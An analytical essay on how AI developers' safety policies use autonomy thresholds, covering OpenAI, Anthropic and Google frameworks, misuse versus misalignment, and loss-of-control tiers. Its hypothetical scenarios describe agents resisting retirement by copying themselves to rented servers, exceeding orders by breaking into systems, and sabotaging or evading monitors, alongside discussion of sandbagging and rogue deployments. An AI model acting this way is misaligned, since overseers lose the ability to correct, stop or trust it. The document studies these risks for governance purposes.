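# Autonomy thresholds as shared indicators of misuse and loss-of-control risk

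## Autonomy thresholds and the two dangers they warn of

An autonomy threshold is a level of ability to act over many steps with little or no human help. AI developers set it in advance, and models that reach it need stronger safeguards. It is one kind of capability threshold; others concern help with biological weapons, hacking, or the automation of AI research. Developers set out these thresholds in published safety policies, the first of which appeared in late 2023. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve such policies in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and nine of them include capability thresholds. Autonomy is unusual among the abilities they cover because it bears on two dangers. A malicious person could use a model that can plan, acquire resources and keep itself running, and such a model could also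 act on harmful goals of its own.

Suppose an agent, an AI model with access to tools such as a browser, a command line and a payment account, can rent servers and earn money from small programming jobs. When one of its processes crashes, it reads the error log, fixes the fault and restarts the process. A criminal instructs it to extort money from medical clinics. For weeks it looks for clinics with outdated software, breaks in and sends ransom demands. It pays for its servers out of the proceeds and moves to a new hosting company whenever the old one closes its account.

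Suppose a firm has asked the same agent only to keep a price-comparison website online. During training, the model acquired a tendency to keep itself running regardless of its instructions, though nobody gave it that goal. When the firm decides to retire it, the agent rents servers elsewhere, copies itself to them and takes paid jobs to pay for them.

The hosting companies would see much the same thing in both cases: a new customer, a valid payment and a program that restarts itself. A test of the agent's skills before release would also give the same score. But the goal came from a different source in each case, and that changes who can do something about it. The extortion agent is working for a person, whom a company can ban and the police can arrest, and who can presumably call the agent off. No such person is directing the runaway website agent. The firm using it is also the party it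 works against, so the firm cannot simply trust the agent's own reports. The danger from a misaligned model may also begin earlier. A criminal needs access to the model, which usually comes with public release or theft, while a misaligned model may already be at work during internal deployment, when the company that trained it uses it in-house, often before release.

### Thresholds as if-then rules

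A capability threshold is a company's promise to respond in a particular way if a model's test results reach a level the company chose beforehand. For instance, a company might promise that if an agent can set up a paid server under realistic conditions in more than half of its attempts, nobody will run it with open internet access until a monitoring system is in place. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* starts with a threat model, which is an account of how severe harm could come about, then sets a threshold that testers can measure, and then specifies the safeguards that must exist before deployment.

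*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues for basing thresholds on a model's abilities because nobody can yet reliably estimate the chance that it will lead to harm. US aviation rules limit risk directly, capping the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing at one in a billion per flight-hour. AI companies could in principle do the same, for example by capping any increase in the chance that criminals cause a given amount of damage. Koessler and colleagues instead recommend that a company decide how much risk is acceptable, trace the paths from a model's abilities to the harm, find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit, and set the threshold there.

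Ability is then an imperfect proxy for risk. Koessler and colleagues name several factors it leaves out, including the number, capacity and willingness of malicious actors, and how well society has prepared. Those factors matter for the extortion agent. For the website agent, the missing factors are what the model tends to do and what its surroundings let it do. The same autonomy score can therefore go with a large risk of one kind and a small risk of the other.

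The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) separates two thresholds that companies apply in sequence. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. A model reaches an enabling capability threshold when it has an ability that could make extreme harm possible if the company deployed it without further safeguards. Harm will not necessarily follow, but the company must then examine the risk more closely. An acceptable deployment threshold, which the Forum also applies to further training, determines whether the company may go ahead with the safeguards it has added. A test of autonomy can show whether a model has reached the first threshold, but not whether the safeguards are sufficient, because that depends on whom they have to stop. In the Forum's example, Amazon asks whether its safeguards keep malicious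 actors from reliably drawing out the dangerous ability. This is a sensible test for misuse, but it does not cover an agent that uses the ability without anyone drawing it out.

Events in August 2026 showed how the two dangers can arise together. OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra, a model in development, might meet its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Around the same time, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that another unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI cited both in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) as reasons for urgent work on monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training. Those measures mostly guard against a model that misbehaves, even though they were prompted partly by a hacking threshold, which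 one would expect to concern misuse by hackers.

### Misuse, misalignment and the cases between

Misuse is severe harm that a person causes by deliberately using a model. A misaligned model pursues goals that its developer and users did not intend. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) distinguishes the two by who the adversary is, which is the user in misuse and the AI system in misalignment, where the system takes actions that it knows the developer did not intend. The paper treats mistakes separately because they involve no adversary. The system causes harm without realising it, as when an agent wipes a database because it misread a file name.

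The person or organisation on whose behalf a model acts is usually called its principal. In the extortion case, the danger comes from the principal, whom the agent serves faithfully, whereas the website agent has stopped serving its principal.

A model can acquire a goal that nobody gave it in ordinary ways. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Training had rewarded "get the coin" and "go there" equally, and the agent had learned the wrong goal. A developer can also state a goal badly, so that the model scores well on the stated measure while doing poorly at what the developer intended.

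Loss of control is an outcome in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Definitions differ on which people must have lost that ability. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) compares two. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model, whereas the *International AI Safety Report* requires that systems operate outside anyone's control. On the stricter reading, the extortion agent is under control for as long as the criminal can switch it off, even if neither the police nor the developer can. Misalignment and loss of control can each occur without the other. A misaligned chatbot without tools is easy to turn off, while an obedient agent could escape everyone's control if its principal ordered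 it to resist shutdown and then lost the means to cancel the order. Bengio and colleagues accept that someone could design or instruct a system to undermine human control, though they call misalignment the more common concern.

Real cases may not fit neatly into either misuse or loss of control. For example, a thief orders an agent to steal card numbers from one shop. The agent finds the shop's defences too strong, so it breaks into the payment processor that serves a thousand others and continues after the thief tells it to stop. The theft is misuse, but nobody ordered the spread, and arresting the thief would not end it. In the reverse case, a researcher asks for a dataset by Friday, and the agent gets it by breaking into a university server. The order was harmless, so a check on the user would find nothing wrong. The agent pursued exactly the goal it was given, but by means nobody intended.

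*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that alignment methods may make a system controllable enough to carry out people's instructions without making it robust against bad ones. It also suggests that making a system less agentic lowers the risk from misalignment but raises the risk of misuse, because it removes one possible obstacle to carrying out a harmful order.

All of this turns on propensity, which is what a model tends to do as opposed to what it is able to do. Bengio and colleagues treat a harmful propensity as one of three conditions for loss of control, along with sufficient capabilities and a deployment environment that offers the opportunity. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, tried to put numbers on a similar division. They scored 13 models on misaligned motive, on harmful capability (autonomy included)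 and on the ability to evade monitoring, and multiplied the three:

risk score = motive × capability × evasion

The product is zero if any factor is zero, so a very capable model with no misaligned motive would score zero. The researchers then ran the models through 400 simulated cases and counted a failure only when a model completed the harmful objective and the monitor missed it. Across models, the score and the average failure rate had a correlation of 0.84. This figure calls for some caution because there were only 13 models and the researchers built the test scenarios from the same factors as the score. A threshold based on capability alone would have treated GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro alike, since their capabilities were similar, but GPT-5.2 failed comparatively rarely and Gemini 3 Pro was more prone to loss of control.

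### The parts of autonomy

Autonomy consists of several abilities, and a model can have some without the others. Long-horizon planning is the ability to break a distant goal into steps and keep to them over hours or weeks. Tool use lets the model carry out the plan by running commands, using web pages and making payments. Recovery from errors is easier to overlook but may matter more than either. Suppose an agent gets each step of a 100-step task right 99% of the time. If a single error ends the attempt, the agent finishes with probability 0.99^100, about 37%. If it makes errors just as often but notices and repairs nine in ten of them, the chance of a fatal error at each step drops to 0.1%, and it finishes with probability 0.999^100, about 90%.

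Resource acquisition means getting money, accounts and computing power. An agent attempting this has to get past institutions that exist to stop strangers from doing it. Early in 2026, Bengio and colleagues cited cloud providers' identity checks as a step that models could not reliably pass. Replication means running further copies. METR describes autonomous replication as models' ability to copy themselves across servers, manage their own deployment and earn revenue to pay for it, so the term already includes several of the other parts. Many writers add adaptation to obstacles and call the combination autonomous replication and adaptation, or ARA.

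Full replication requires the model's weights, the parameters that make up the trained model. A criminal who rents access over the internet does not have the weights, so their agent can copy only the program that calls the model, and every copy stops working when the developer closes the account. The developer cannot stop copies this way if the weights are publicly available, or if a thief or the model itself has copied them out of the company.

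Persistence against shutdown, the ability to keep going while others try to stop it, needs separate treatment because an agent may be able to start operating on its own without being able to last. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR examined whether AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", its term for a group of agents that operate on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but that they lacked the means to make one highly robust. METR expected the gap between starting a rogue deployment and sustaining one to narrow substantially within months.

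### Ability and permission

People also call an agent autonomous when it is allowed to work unsupervised. This permission varies independently of ability. A company can give a weak agent unsupervised access to customer accounts while keeping a very capable one in a sealed test environment where a person approves every command. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent's surroundings by how critical the systems around it are, what it can reach, and what it may do there. An agent with access to cloud computing has opportunities to replicate that a customer-service chatbot lacks, even if both use the same model.

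Developers can build an argument for safety on this difference. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces a passage in which OpenAI gives five possible grounds for claiming that a misaligned model could not do severe harm. Only one is that the model lacks autonomous ability. Two concern its propensities: it reliably applies human values, or it reliably follows instructions that rule out the harm. The other two are safeguards in its surroundings, effective oversight and an architecture that denies the model the access it would need.

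A model's surroundings limit its risk only where the developer controls them. A criminal who runs a model on private servers can grant it every permission it can use. An agent that is good at finding software flaws may also gain permissions by finding a flaw in the software that confines it. Bengio and colleagues therefore count the access a system can gain as well as the access it has. This is a good reason to keep a threshold on ability even where permissions are narrow.

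Three kinds of protection should follow when a model reaches the threshold. Misuse safeguards keep malicious people from using a dangerous ability, through refusals, filters and checks on users. Control measures, such as narrow permissions and monitoring, limit the harm a model can do even if it is misaligned. Weight security protects the stored parameters against theft, tampering or removal by the model itself. The policies have not given the three equal emphasis. METR's list of their common elements has entries for weight security and for deployment measures against unauthorised use, but no separate entry for control measures.

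The three are also needed at different times. Control measures matter from the first time a capable agent runs inside the company, misuse safeguards from the moment outsiders can access it, and weight security for as long as the weights are worth stealing. It is unclear whether a single autonomy threshold can trigger all three at the right time.

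## How AI companies have written autonomy into their thresholds

Between September 2023 and May 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a safety policy with a threshold for autonomy. All three thresholds covered much the same ability, which was to obtain resources and use them to keep copies of the model running. The policies differed on who would use this ability to do harm. Each company has since removed general autonomy from its main list of thresholds and now relies on narrower abilities, chiefly automating AI research and evading oversight.

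### The first autonomy thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) linked autonomy to both misuse and loss of control. It listed "model autonomy" as one of four risk categories, alongside cybersecurity, persuasion, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI wrote that autonomy "enables actors to run scaled misuse" that adapts to changing conditions and evades attempts to shut it down. Autonomy is also a prerequisite for resource acquisition, self-improvement and self-exfiltration. Self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights out of the company, does not require a malicious user.

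OpenAI divided the category into four levels.

| Level | What the model can do | OpenAI's rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Take single actions when someone explicitly instructs it to | The steps are generally clear and the outcomes easy to understand |
| Medium | Chain varied actions together and acquire resources, for example by starting a cloud server or completing a paid job on Fiverr; or do well-specified coding tasks on a small practice codebase | The model understands programming well and copes moderately with real-world errors |
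| High | Carry out open-ended, novel machine-learning tasks on a production codebase that amount to a significant step towards self-improvement | AI research speeds up at once, though limited access to computing power still restricts the model |
| Critical | Survive and replicate profitably "in the wild" with minimal instruction; or copy itself out past current security; or do AI research with no human help | People would find the model very difficult to control, and automated research could set off runaway self-improvement |

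These levels measure different abilities rather than increasing amounts of one. Medium covers errands and simple coding, High covers research inside an AI company, and a model can reach Critical through either self-sufficiency or research. A model might be very good at improving OpenAI's training code and still fail a hosting company's identity check. A High rating would therefore have been weak evidence of whether a criminal could leave the model running unattended for a month.

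OpenAI's explanation of the autonomy levels also leaves out malicious users. OpenAI justified each cybersecurity level by what it would do for attackers, but for autonomy it discussed the speed of research and the difficulty of controlling the model. The wording of the Critical level still allows for a malicious user, because "minimal human instruction" means that a person may start the model as long as they do not list the methods it should use.

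OpenAI called its levels speculative and said it had grouped some risks together for operational efficiency and to keep the list short. One odd result of the grouping was that tests of deception belonged to the persuasion category, so OpenAI would have scored a model's ability to mislead its overseers separately from its ability to escape them.

The first version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, described an ability very close to OpenAI's Critical level but defined the whole autonomy domain as risks of misuse by people. A model reached "Autonomy level 1" if it could acquire resources by itself and use them to run and sustain more copies of itself on hardware it rented. Google reasoned that an adaptable model could do harm in many ways, and that one able to expand its own capacity could do so on a large scale without running short of resources. Google added that this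 activity might be especially hard to constrain if the model was "misused or supported by well-equipped bad actors".

The word "supported" could describe an agent that has its own plans and finds human helpers, but Google did not develop the idea. It even classed automated AI research as a misuse risk, because mismanagement of such a model could help malicious actors build powerful AI. Google mentioned misaligned AI only under future work, noting that protection against systems acting adversarially towards humans might require new evaluations and control measures.

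OpenAI would thus have taken a given result on a replication test as a sign that people might be unable to stop the model, while Google would have taken the same result as a sign that the model was a powerful tool for well-equipped criminals.

Anthropic was the first of the three to adopt a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), in September 2023, and the first to drop it. A model that reached the threshold would have needed a higher AI Safety Level (ASL), Anthropic's term for a set of safeguards of a given strength. Anthropic explains in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it had wanted "to establish some threshold" while it developed a better sense of the threats. By October 2024 it had concluded that ARA, at the levels it first considered, did not call for the next set, ASL-3. It replaced the threshold with a checkpoint, which prompts more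 testing and faster preparation but does not automatically raise the safeguards.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set an autonomy checkpoint at the ability to perform a wide range of two- to eight-hour software engineering tasks without help. Anthropic regarded this ability as a step towards automated AI research. The policy mentioned autonomous replication only in brackets, as an example of another ability that might deserve similar attention.

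*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critique of the 2024 revision, objects that this aside was all that remained on the subject. It found nothing else in the new policy about self-exfiltration, control measures or scheming, which is a model's covert pursuit of its own goals. The old policy had been about "containment", which was meant to cover both a model escaping and a thief stealing it, though the critique concedes that this hardly applied at ASL-3. The new policy was only about security, which is a real narrowing. Anthropic was still concerned about misaligned models, however, and by 2025 it had attached that concern to its thresholds for automated research.

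### Automated research as the new threshold

In April 2025, OpenAI split "model autonomy" into three parts. AI self-improvement became a tracked category, with capability thresholds and required safeguards. Long-range autonomy and autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) became research categories, which OpenAI studies without setting High or Critical levels.

A model reaches the High threshold for self-improvement when its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it is an agent that surpasses human research scientists, or if it speeds up progress so much that a new generation of models, comparable to the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. The acceleration has to be sustainable for several months.

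In the harm OpenAI describes here, new abilities and risks might arrive faster than its oversight could identify and handle them, and people might lose control of the system as a result. This could happen without anyone intending harm, even at a company with an obedient model and honest staff.

Anthropic's 2025 policy had two thresholds for automated research. A model reached AI R&D-4 if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher, and AI R&D-5 if it could dramatically accelerate the growth of AI capabilities. When Anthropic changed its security rules in May 2025, it explained which threats it was worried about. For biological and similar weapons, the danger was that large numbers of users would gain access to an unguarded model. For AI R&D-4, it was "autonomous internal sabotage" by Anthropic's own models inside the company, which generally doesn't require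 anyone to steal the weights. A year earlier, Google had considered much the same ability but worried about malicious outsiders.

AI R&D-4 soon became hard to apply. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The company published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, and two weeks later it replaced the entire policy.

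The version in force since July 2026 has a threshold called "Automated R&D". It applies to fields in which rapid progress could threaten international security or upset the global balance of power, such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI. For now, Anthropic evaluates only AI research. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. Anthropic would also consider the threshold crossed if the pace of AI progress doubled, the automation of research was plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seemed likely to accelerate progress further.

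Doubling the pace means fitting two years of progress into one. Suppose that in an ordinary year computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years multiply to 9 × 9 = 81, so a doubled pace means roughly an 81-fold gain in one year. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve this, because doubling the input does not always double the progress.

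Anthropic compares the pace of progress with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest such rate it has observed over at least three generations of models. In July it decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools made progress much faster but other causes slowed it by the same amount, leaving the overall rate constant. The threshold is supposed to capture the onset of dramatic self-improvement, and Anthropic acknowledges that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

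Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) no longer has an autonomy domain. It has two levels for machine-learning research. A model reaches "automation level 1" if it can do all the work of any Google team working to improve AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost. It reaches "acceleration level 1" once someone has used it to speed up AI development and progress has become substantially faster than in the past.

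The acceleration level and the similar criteria at OpenAI and Anthropic depend on what happens after researchers start using a model, so they are not strictly levels of ability and nobody can fully test for them beforehand. OpenAI calls its speed criterion a lagging indicator. Google plans to use evidence about its own progress alongside tests, because it reasons that no outside group is likely to put significantly more effort into machine-learning research than it does. This is a sensible way to measure research speed but a poor early warning of sabotage, because a misaligned model would have been helping to build its successors while the evidence accumulated.

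In these policies, automated research has largely replaced general autonomy as a shared indicator of misuse and loss-of-control risk. Google now expects it to increase risks from both misuse and misalignment, and warns that an actor "(or AI systems)" with enough computing power could use a model that can automate research to reach much more dangerous abilities. Anthropic's recommendations for this threshold are more specific. They address outside users (including teams backed by powerful states), the company's own employees up to the chief executive, and models that have acquired dangerous goals.

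### Evasion, sabotage and access

OpenAI's 2025 definition of ARA is the most explicit attempt to cover both misuse and loss of control with one ability. It describes a model that can survive, replicate, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit illegal acts that together cause severe harm, "whether when explicitly instructed, or at its own initiative". OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

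The definition also excludes harm that relies on abilities in the tracked categories. An agent that breaks into clinics and demands ransoms would presumably count under cybersecurity, even if it was also good at renting servers and replacing closed accounts. ARA therefore covers only agents that cause enormous damage without advanced hacking, biological or chemical weapons, or accelerated AI research. It is hard to think of a convincing example, although a very large number of frauds might qualify.

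Long-range autonomy is a model's ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, enough to execute a severe threat such as a cyberattack. The definition leaves open whether a human asked for the attack. If a model with this ability also reaches High in a tracked category, OpenAI proposes to require a report on safeguards against misalignment, which suggests that it was thinking mainly of risk from the model itself rather than from people misusing it.

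Two of OpenAI's other research categories cover behaviour that would defeat its precautions. Sandbagging means performing significantly differently in safety or capability tests than under real conditions. A model undermines safeguards if, for example, it deceives people, colludes with the models that monitor it or plants weaknesses in the safeguards' code. OpenAI defines both categories by "ability and propensity", whereas it defines long-range autonomy and ARA by ability alone. The difference matters because a model inclined to deceive its overseers is itself faulty, whoever is using it.

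Google's 2026 framework similarly places weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation under misuse, which it defines as threat actors using a model's abilities to cause harm. A separate section covers machine-learning research and misalignment. It includes a "tracked capability level", a threshold below the critical ones at which significant but not severe harm becomes possible.

A model reaches that level when it has enough situational awareness and stealth that, without further safeguards, Google cannot rule out the model "significantly undermining human control." Google defines situational awareness as the ability to discover and use relevant details of the deployment setting, and stealth as the ability to get around basic oversight.

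Google's 2024 threshold, Autonomy level 1, concerned what a model could obtain in the outside world, while the new level concerns what it could do without its overseers noticing. An agent that openly rents servers under its own name could meet the old threshold but not the new one. A coding model that plants a hidden flaw in its successor's training code might meet only the new one, since it would never need to rent anything.

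Google also allows itself to accept the remaining risk at this level if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have the propensities needed to cause significant harm. It makes no such allowance for its misuse thresholds, presumably because in misuse the intent comes from a person.

Anthropic's current policy includes a threshold that depends partly on how people use a model. The threshold, "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings", applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the system could carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe.

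Anthropic expects this threshold to apply first inside major AI companies, where a model could influence how its successors are trained or tamper with the evidence about their safety. It might later apply to governments. The threshold requires only moderate ability, so a model that writes and reviews most of a company's training code might cross it, while a more capable model in a sealed test environment might not. A company could therefore cross the threshold by giving an existing model more access, without training a new one.

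Despite the threshold's title, Anthropic includes systems that someone has directed towards sabotage "either deliberately or inadvertently", as well as models acting alone. For example, an employee might secretly train a model to weaken the safety checks on its successors. This would be misuse, but the model would then behave much as a misaligned one would, and its other users would have no reason to suspect it or the employee.

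In May 2026, OpenAI added thresholds for loss of control in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to show how it meets legal requirements, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI (2026) says the *Preparedness Framework* "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. The new document also covers smaller disasters, and its definition of severe harm includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

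OpenAI's definition of loss of control there closely matches the European code's, but it expressly includes evading the control of a developer or user. It also includes autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The three tiers combine a model's autonomy with its ability to deceive and its potential for unauthorised action:

- **Tier 1.** The model reliably completes complex, multi-step tasks but falls short of expert humans. It deceives only in narrow scenarios with heavy prompting.
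- **Tier 2.** The model broadly matches an expert on complex, sustained tasks. It can reliably evade many methods of detection, including monitoring of its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works.
- **Tier 3.** The model surpasses the best human experts on most complex projects and can work alone for extended periods. Monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out that it is evading human control.

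OpenAI's examples for Tier 3 include a model that can acquire resources and expand its capacity "against active countermeasures". This is close to what it called Critical autonomy in 2023, but the model must now also be stealthy and better than human experts at most complex work. A less capable agent that only sustained itself on rented servers would not meet that description. OpenAI calls the tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement.

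### Autonomous agents in the hands of criminals

As the autonomy thresholds in these policies shifted towards loss of control, the policies came to cover criminal use of autonomous agents mainly under cybersecurity. In 2024, Google had a threshold called "Cyber autonomy level 1" for models that could fully automate opportunistic attacks on organisations with weak security. The agent that extorts clinics fits this description almost exactly.

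The 2026 version has a single cyber threshold, "Cyber uplift level 1", for models that help enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. Google measures uplift, the advantage a person gains from a model, against a world without generative AI. The new wording does not require the model to act autonomously. Google still assesses agency and tool use as "cross-cutting capabilities", so autonomy now contributes to the judgement about cyberattacks but has no level of its own.

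OpenAI has kept autonomy in its definitions of hacking ability. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. It reaches Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits for them without human intervention, or if it can plan and execute new kinds of attack on such targets given only a high-level goal.

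OpenAI's cyber category also covers the model itself as an attacker. OpenAI warned that a model with both hacking skill and long-range autonomy might get past the sandboxing and monitoring that constrain it, which could compromise the company's ability to track and mitigate all other risks. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, points out that cybersecurity is the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. Self-improvement does not trigger them, even though OpenAI was explicitly worried about losing human control in that category.

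In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI concluded that its model Astra met the Critical threshold, the first model to do so. Given suitable tools and access, Astra could discover unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them "without a person guiding each step". That phrase describes autonomy, although the threshold is for cybersecurity. The categories may soon change again, since OpenAI announced in August that it would develop the *Preparedness Framework* further, to bring its safeguards together across training and deployment and to take better account of the environments in which models operate.

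### Why general autonomy lost its threshold

In 2025, OpenAI explained that it now tracks an ability only if the resulting risk meets five criteria. There must be a plausible route to harm, tests must be able to measure the ability, and the harm must be severe, impossible to bring about with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI judged that self-improvement posed a distinct risk of this kind and needed different tests from the rest of autonomy. It considered the threat models for long-range autonomy and ARA "not yet sufficiently mature", but thought both could qualify later.

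Anthropic's reason was that it had set its original ARA threshold too low to justify the safeguards attached to it. The two explanations are compatible, because a company that cannot say how an ability leads to catastrophe will also find it hard to say where the threshold for that ability should be.

Google has always derived its critical levels from specific paths to severe harm, which may help explain why its autonomy domain disappeared, though this is an inference. An agent that rents servers and runs copies of itself harms nobody until it does something else, such as attacking a hospital or sabotaging research, so a threshold for that other activity will often be more informative.

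Commercial pressure may also have played a part, though none of the three companies gives it as a reason. Useful agents need many of the skills that OpenAI placed at its Medium level in 2023, so a low threshold for general autonomy would cover ordinary products as well as dangerous models. Companies that sell agents have an interest in avoiding that.

The change has made the thresholds more relevant to particular harms but in some respects harder to measure. Testers can observe whether an agent rents a server and starts a working copy of itself, but they have much more difficulty establishing that a model could have evaded oversight, or that automation caused the pace of research to double. A self-sustaining agent of moderate skill may also reach none of the narrower thresholds, even though a criminal could use it to commit many small crimes. How much this matters depends on whether such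 an agent could do catastrophic harm without also being a capable hacker, weapons adviser or manipulator. OpenAI has kept ARA under study, which suggests that it does not consider the question settled.

The table lists the main thresholds and categories by date. Where a company did not directly name the actor it feared, the last column gives an inference, marked as such, from the company's rationale.

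| Framework | Date | Capability | Feared actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 | September 2023 | Autonomous replication and adaptation | Provisional threshold, with the threats still under study |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (Beta) | December 2023 | Model autonomy | Malicious users and the model itself |
| Google, version 1.0 | May 2024 | Autonomy level 1 | Malicious users |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 | April 2025 | AI self-improvement | No particular actor; progress outruns oversight (inferred) |
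| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 | April 2025 | Autonomous replication and adaptation, as a research category | A model acting on instructions or on its own initiative |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | May 2025 | AI R&D-4 | A misaligned model inside the company |
| Google, version 3.1 | April 2026 | Stealth and situational awareness | A misaligned model |
| Google, version 3.1 | April 2026 | Acceleration and automation of machine-learning research | Threat actors and misaligned models |
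| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | May 2026 | Loss of control, in three tiers | The model itself (inferred) |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | July 2026 | Moderate autonomy and subterfuge, combined with heavy reliance and extensive access | A misaligned model, or one that someone has directed towards sabotage |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | July 2026 | Automated R&D | Outside users, company insiders and misaligned models |

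## The argument that one capability serves both an attacker and a misaligned model

OpenAI's definition of ARA covers a model that acts on someone's orders and a model that acts on its own initiative. The argument for treating the two alike has three premises:

1. Autonomy increases the harm that a malicious person can do with a model.
2. A model needs autonomy to do severe harm by itself.
3. The two dangers become severe at similar levels of autonomy, so one measurement indicates both.

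If all three are true, one threshold can warn of both dangers.

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) gives an early version of this reasoning. It proposes that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming it is misused or misaligned. A developer who follows this rule does not have to estimate how many people will try to misuse the model or how likely it is to have harmful goals. For deployment, the paper treats the two dangers separately, calling for very strong controls against misuse and for tests of whether the model behaves as intended.

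One reason to expect an overlap is the instrumental convergence thesis, which *Misalignment or misuse?* discusses at length. According to the thesis, some intermediate goals, such as gathering power and resources, are useful for a wide range of final goals. Money, servers and spare copies would help an agent extort clinics or keep a price-comparison website online after the owner wants it gone. The thesis is about what an AI system would have reason to seek, but it also implies that skill at getting these resources is useful for the same wide range of goals.

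A low autonomy score is nevertheless more reassuring about loss of control than about misuse. If a model needs autonomy to cause severe harm on its own, a model without autonomy cannot do so. But a criminal can still work with a model that can do little by itself. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes how Google DeepMind uses tests to argue that misuse is implausible because a model lacks the necessary abilities. That inference is sound when the tests cover every ability an attacker would need from the model, and autonomy may not be one of them.

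### Attackers who do part of the work themselves

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) distinguishes three ways AI can help attackers. It can make an attack more likely to succeed, let attackers launch more attacks, or let them target larger and better-defended victims. Autonomy probably matters most for the number of attacks, because attackers' working hours limit how many they can run.

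Suppose ten criminals each work 40 hours a week and a break-in takes 20 hours of skilled labour. Together they can manage 20 break-ins a week. If an agent reduces the human work to one hour per break-in, they can manage 400. This supports the premise that autonomy increases harm, but it also shows that misuse can become severe well below full autonomy, because the agent in this example still needs human help with every break-in.

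Some attackers need no autonomy from the model. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares an attacker's progress to climbing a ladder to the point where a given harm becomes feasible. Attackers begin with some rungs in place, such as money, expertise or a laboratory, and AI may add the missing ones. CSIS also describes a peaceful project from August 2026 in which researchers used genomic language models to generate thousands of candidate genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that kill bacteria. Specialists did everything else, including synthesising and testing nearly 300 of the genomes, from which they recovered 16 viable viruses. A hostile state laboratory could divide the work in the same way, and an autonomy test would give no warning of it.

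The best reply is that an autonomy threshold does not have to cover every kind of misuse, because companies have separate thresholds for biological weapons and hacking. Its purpose is to cover harm that a few people previously lacked the staff to cause. Accomplices cost money, make mistakes and sometimes talk to the police. An agent that replaces them would let one person run a campaign that used to require an organisation.

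This argument is a good reason to keep autonomy on the list of dangerous abilities, but it does not establish a single level at which autonomy becomes dangerous. A well-staffed gang could do severe harm with an agent that needs constant help, while a lone amateur would need one that handles nearly everything. Whoever sets the threshold must therefore decide which attacker it is for.

### Trusted models that need little autonomy

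The runaway website agent had to find servers, money and a way past hosting companies. A coding agent inside an AI company starts with computing power and a valid account, and the company's staff expect it to change the code.

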